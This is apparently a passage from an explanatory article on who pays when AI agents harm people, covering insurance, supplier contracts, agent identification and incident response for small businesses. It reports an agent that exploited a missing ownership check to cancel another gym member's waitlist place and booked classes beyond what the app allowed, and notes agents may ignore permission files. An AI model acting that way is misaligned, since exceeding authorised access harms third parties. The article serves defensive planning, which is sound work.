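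Insurance makes a small risk of a large loss affordable. If 100,000 users caused five injuries a year, each costing A$500,000, each user would contribute A$25 a year plus a share of the insurer's costs. The heart patient's compensation would then not depend on the responsible user's wealth.

Critics of compulsory insurance reply that this calculation works only if the accidents are independent. Car crashes happen one at a time, but a bad update to a popular model could make thousands of agents misbehave on the same day. If the update caused 500 injuries, insurers would owe A$250 million but would have collected only A$2.5 million in premiums. Insurers are already cautious. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered them clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover.

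Insurance is also hard to fund for free software. OpenClaw claims 4.5 million new agents a week. At A$25 each per year, insuring one week's new agents would cost more than A$110 million a year, and the program earns nothing from its users. The non-profit foundation that now looks after OpenClaw has paid staff and major donors, including OpenAI, but it could not pay that much. Requiring users to insure their agents would avoid this problem, but it would be harder to enforce than car insurance, because police can look up a number plate, while nobody can easily tell whether an agent on a home computer is insured.

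Victoria's scheme for road injuries is one model for a legislature willing to accept these costs. Vehicle owners pay a charge with their registration, and a public insurer compensates injured people without asking who was at fault, even if nobody finds the driver. That would suit victims of AI agents, who may never learn whose agent harmed them. But the scheme covers only death and injury, so a similar one for AI agents would compensate the heart patient but not the passenger who lost A$500.

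## What small businesses should change now that agents use their systems

When an agent cancels a customer's booking at a gym, clinic or salon, the customer complains to the business and may have a consumer guarantee claim against it. But if the business rents its booking software, only the supplier can repair the code. The business may not know the code is faulty, because the app can seem to work perfectly.

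Agents make these flaws more dangerous. To cancel a stranger's place by hand, a member would have had to study the messages between the app and the server, then write and send a new one. Few people would do that for a fitness class, but Gupta notes that an agent acting for a customer can find such a flaw in seconds. In its notice on the gym case, the Australian Signals Directorate warned online services that agents might exploit flaws "at speed and scale".

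If one booking in 1,000 led to a wrongful cancellation, a gym with 50 members who each used an agent to book a weekly class could expect two or three a year. The number of agents is also rising. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) reports that more than half of the traffic to sites on its network is now automated, and that AI agents are the fastest-growing part of it.

### What to change first

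The most cost-effective step for a small business is to email its supplier and ask whether the server checks that a booking belongs to the account sending the command. The business should ask for an answer about each command that shows, changes or cancels a booking, because the gym's system did make this check when someone booked a class or joined a waitlist. A salesperson who knew only that could honestly have said that the system checked ownership. The business should also ask when someone last tested each command by using one customer's account on another customer's booking.

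A written answer is useful evidence that the business chose its supplier with care. If the answer is false, the business may be able to sue the supplier for misleading conduct.

The second measure is to make cancellations reversible. Bird's agent could not restore the removed member, but staff could do it easily if the system marked entries as cancelled instead of erasing them and kept a record of when each member joined the queue. Reversal is harder once somebody else has the place, as happened in one of Aikido's test runs, because restoring the first member means taking the place from the second. A short delay before the system reassigns a place would help, though just before a class it might leave the place unused.

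The delay is useful only if the removed member hears about the cancellation, so the system should message the person who holds a booking or waitlist place whenever it changes, not just the account that sent the command. In this case the member apparently heard nothing, although the class was days away and a text message would have given them time to complain. A gym can test its notifications by cancelling a staff member's waitlist place and checking whether they get a message.

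Logs should record which account sent each command, whose booking it affected and when. The supplier can then produce a daily list of cases where one customer's account cancelled another customer's booking. The list should always be empty, and at the gym it would have exposed the flaw within a day. Keeping logs for a year is a reasonable compromise between the six years in which a customer may be able to sue and the Privacy Act's rule against keeping personal information that isn't needed. If someone complains, the business should keep the relevant entries for longer.

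Men's Fitness also recommends rate limits and alerts for unusual activity. A rate limit would not have prevented the member's removal, because the agent needed only one command. But if an account could cancel only three bookings an hour, an agent would need about ten hours to clear a waitlist of 30 people. An alert might have helped more at the gym. Axios reports that the agent booked classes months ahead, which the app did not allow. If it did, those bookings were a clear sign that something was sending commands outside the app, and an alert might have given somebody time to prevent the cancellation, if that came later.

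The last measure is to publish an address for reporting flaws and have someone read the messages. Bird reported the flaw to the booking company, but another customer might only know to contact the gym. The gym can forward such a report without understanding it. The measure costs almost nothing, but it comes last because it depends on someone finding the flaw and choosing to report it.

### Whether to allow customers' agents

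A business can ban customers' agents, tolerate them or give them an approved route into its system. Several large companies have chosen to ban them. *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents* (Neely, The Verge, 2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase and Charles Schwab block agents from customer accounts, and Delta stops them from booking tickets. Yelp admits only agents that pay for its data. AEI, an American think tank, reports that eBay's user agreement bans "buy-for-me agents".

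A business that bans agents in its terms can suspend a customer who uses one. The ban may also help to show that an agent's access was unauthorised, though the appeals court in Amazon's case against Perplexity left that question open. But a ban does not keep agents out. According to Tech Policy Press, websites' published rules for bots are voluntary, and any program can identify itself as the Chrome browser. OpenClaw runs on the customer's own computer and uses the customer's login, so a small gym would find it hard to detect. A ban also would not defeat the removed member's consumer guarantee claim.

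A ban also has drawbacks. Neely reports that Meta told companies blocking its agent, Muse, that they are turning away the customer behind it. Some customers may rely on an agent because a disability makes the app hard to use, and they could complain of indirect discrimination. A ban would also not ease the rush for popular classes, which led Bird to use an agent. A ballot for those classes, or a standing weekly booking, would give members less reason to use an agent.

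Most small businesses should tolerate agents under clear terms. The terms can make customers responsible for what an agent does through their account, limit agents to the functions in the app, and forbid agents to change other people's bookings. The terms should not make customers pay for every loss, including losses caused by the supplier's mistakes, because a court might find that unfair.

An approved route gives agents a short list of permitted commands, such as viewing free times, making a booking and cancelling it. WebMCP, a proposal by engineers at Google and Microsoft, lets a website publish its functions in a form that agents can use directly. TinyFish, a technology company, reports that Expedia, Booking.com and Shopify are testing WebMCP, but that it is not yet an approved standard and that Firefox and Safari have not committed to it. A salon should wait for its supplier to offer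 such a route. The supplier must also protect the old API, because an agent may use it to do things the approved route doesn't allow.

*Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) proposes a simpler measure, a file on the website that lists what agents may do. According to the paper, many agents will probably comply, as many search engines do with similar files, but others will break the rules. Bird's agent had apparently been given no rule against changing other members' bookings. Such a rule in the file might have stopped it, but the file could not have forced it to comply.

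### How agents identify themselves

Web Bot Auth is the main emerging standard for identifying agents. The company that runs an agent holds a secret key and publishes a matching public key on its website. The agent signs each request with the secret key and includes a link to the public one. The receiving website fetches the public key and uses it to check the signature. A valid signature shows that the request came from someone with that company's key, and the website can then admit, limit or block that company's agents.

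The technical specification is *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), a draft adopted on 1 September by a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. Meunier and Major write that a valid signature does not show whether an agent is benign or whether its request is authorised. If Bird's agent had signed its command, the booking system would have had more information about the sender but would still have cancelled the stranger's place.

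A business cannot treat every unsigned request as suspicious because, as Meunier and Major note, most requests on the web have no signature. AI agents also vary in how consistently they sign. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests, while Google signs only some and calls its system experimental. Visa and Mastercard have built payment schemes for agents on the same foundation. Meta began signing some of Muse's requests around 12 October, but few were signed by the end of the month, according to *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026).

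A signature also identifies the agent's operator, not the customer. In November, Cloudflare, which sells tools for managing bots, introduced a partial solution, a coded user number that lets a website block one abusive customer without blocking everyone who uses the same agent (Rijo, 2026, *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*). Cloudflare's proposals mainly concern agents that run on remote computers, and it discusses local ones such as OpenClaw separately.

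Another scheme, PACT, would let a website that already knows a customer vouch for them anonymously to other websites. Google, Shopify and browser makers support it, according to *Google And Shopify Back Cloudflare’s AI Bot Gatekeeping Initiative* (Montti, 2026). Both schemes matter less to a gym than to a news site, because gym members must log in to book. After asking its supplier about the ownership check, a small business need only ask which standards the supplier supports.

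### What to ask for in the supplier's contract

Small businesses usually have to accept a supplier's standard contract, but they can compare terms before signing and ask for changes when they renew. The most useful promise is that the supplier will check ownership on every command and test those checks after major updates. The supplier should also promise to report promptly any flaw that may have affected the business's customers. There is no report that the booking service told the gym about Bird's email. If the service had done so, the gym could have looked for the removed member.

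The contract should also settle who handles refunds, customers' claims and regulators' inquiries, and whether to keep transaction logs, as Morgan Lewis advises companies that offer booking agents.

The business should also ask for an indemnity against customers' claims that result from a flaw in the software. It should then check the limit on the supplier's liability, which also applies to the indemnity unless the contract says otherwise. If a business pays A$200 a month and the limit is 12 months' fees, it can recover at most A$2,400. That would compensate 133 gym members who each lost A$18, but it would cover very little of a heart patient's A$500,000 claim against a clinic. A clinic should therefore ask for a much higher limit for security failures, and for proof that the supplier is insured up to that limit. In Victoria, the proportionate liability rules may still prevent the clinic from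 enforcing the indemnity for purely financial claims.

Australian law gives small businesses some protection even if the supplier refuses to negotiate. A business that pays A$100,000 or less for a service counts as a consumer under the Australian Consumer Law, so the supplier must provide the service with due care and skill. But a contract for business software can limit the remedy to supplying the service again or paying for a replacement, if that is fair and reasonable. The ban on unfair terms in standard form contracts also protects businesses with fewer than 100 employees or an annual turnover below A$10 million.

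### Whether insurance would pay

General liability insurance mainly covers injury and property damage, so it probably would not have covered the removed member's claim. A cyber or professional liability policy might cover a customer's financial loss, but A$18 would be far below the excess (the part of a claim the policyholder pays), so insurance matters much less to the gym than to a clinic.

A US clinic's general liability policy may now exclude AI. Verisk introduced optional exclusion clauses in January, and the broadest, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) describes two narrower versions, one for advertising injury and one for products and completed work. By April, Chubb, Travelers, AIG and other large insurers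 had filed to use these clauses or their own equivalents. A review found 2,369 exclusion records in force across 49 states by mid-year. These are regulatory filings, so the figure does not measure how many businesses have lost cover.

If one patient's AI agent cancelled another patient's appointment at an American clinic, and the second patient had a heart attack as a result, the clinic's insurer could refuse to pay under a generative AI exclusion, even if the clinic used no AI. Lyons (2026) writes in *Arising Out of AI?* that the exclusion defines generative AI broadly enough to include any trained model that can create text or code, such as Claude. Rosanes explains that the loss's connection to AI triggers the exclusion. The clinic could reply that the injury arose from a missing check that a human could also have exploited. American courts often accept a loose connection as "arising out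 of", but they also tend to interpret ambiguous exclusions in the policyholder's favour, so either side could win.

A business that loses this cover may struggle to replace it. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported in August that no admitted product, meaning one from a state-licensed insurer, filled the gap. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that a policy that does not mention AI could also lead to disputes over whether cyber, professional or other cover applies.

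Verisk's clauses are written for American policies and would not apply to a Melbourne gym unless its insurer adopted similar wording. An Australian business should ask its broker whether any of its policies exclude claims involving AI, and whether the exclusion applies to AI used by customers and strangers as well as by the business itself.

### What to do when an agent harms a customer

Speed matters because restoring a booking in time can prevent the loss altogether. A business should take these steps on the day it learns of the harm:

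1. Restore the booking by hand, in its original position. If somebody else now has the place, create an extra one if possible instead of cancelling a second customer's booking. Suspend the account responsible if it is still sending unusual commands. A clinic should phone the patient first, because a delay in treatment could cause an injury.
2. Tell the customer what happened and what the business has done about it, without naming the agent's user. An apology is sensible, but the business should check its policy before admitting liability or promising compensation, because many insurers require their consent.
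3. Save the relevant logs and messages. Ask the supplier to keep its server records, which it may delete automatically, and ask the agent's user to keep theirs.
4. Notify the supplier and the insurer in writing. Give the supplier the time, the booking and both account identifiers, and ask whether the flaw has affected anyone else. Many cyber and professional policies cover only claims made during the policy period, but under Australian law, prompt notice of the facts before the policy expires can protect the business if the customer sues later.
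5. Check whether the business must report the incident. A business covered by the Privacy Act that suspects a serious data breach must take reasonable steps to assess it within 30 days. One lost waitlist place would not qualify, but unauthorised access to a clinic's appointments might, because they can reveal patients' illnesses. Any business can also report the incident voluntarily to the Australian Signals Directorate.

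### When the business's own agent causes the harm

A small business may also be the user. A salon might ask its agent to book a stall at a trade fair, and the agent might cancel another salon's reservation. The first salon would be in Bird's position, but a court would expect more care from a business. The other salon might also have a claim for misleading conduct, like the rival bidder for the council contract. *Moffatt* suggests that a business is responsible for false answers its agent gives to customers.

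Giving an agent a staff login to the business's own booking system is especially risky because it could remove a customer without exploiting any flaw, and an authorisation check would not stop it. The agent should have its own account that can fill free times but needs a person's approval to cancel or move a booking.

The law firm Morgan Lewis gives the example of an agent that books a non-refundable hotel in Naples, Florida, for a traveller who is flying to Rome. It suggests asking the customer to confirm the destination, dates, price and cancellation terms before the agent makes such a booking. It also recommends deciding in advance what authority the agent has to make, change or cancel reservations, and providing a human who can help if the agent cannot correct its mistake.

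If the agent harms someone, the business should stop it first and should not, as Bird did, ask it to repair the damage. In the trade fair example, the salon should phone the organiser, who can restore the cancelled reservation. The salon should also notify its insurer, though an AI exclusion would be harder to dispute than in the clinic example because the salon chose to use the agent.
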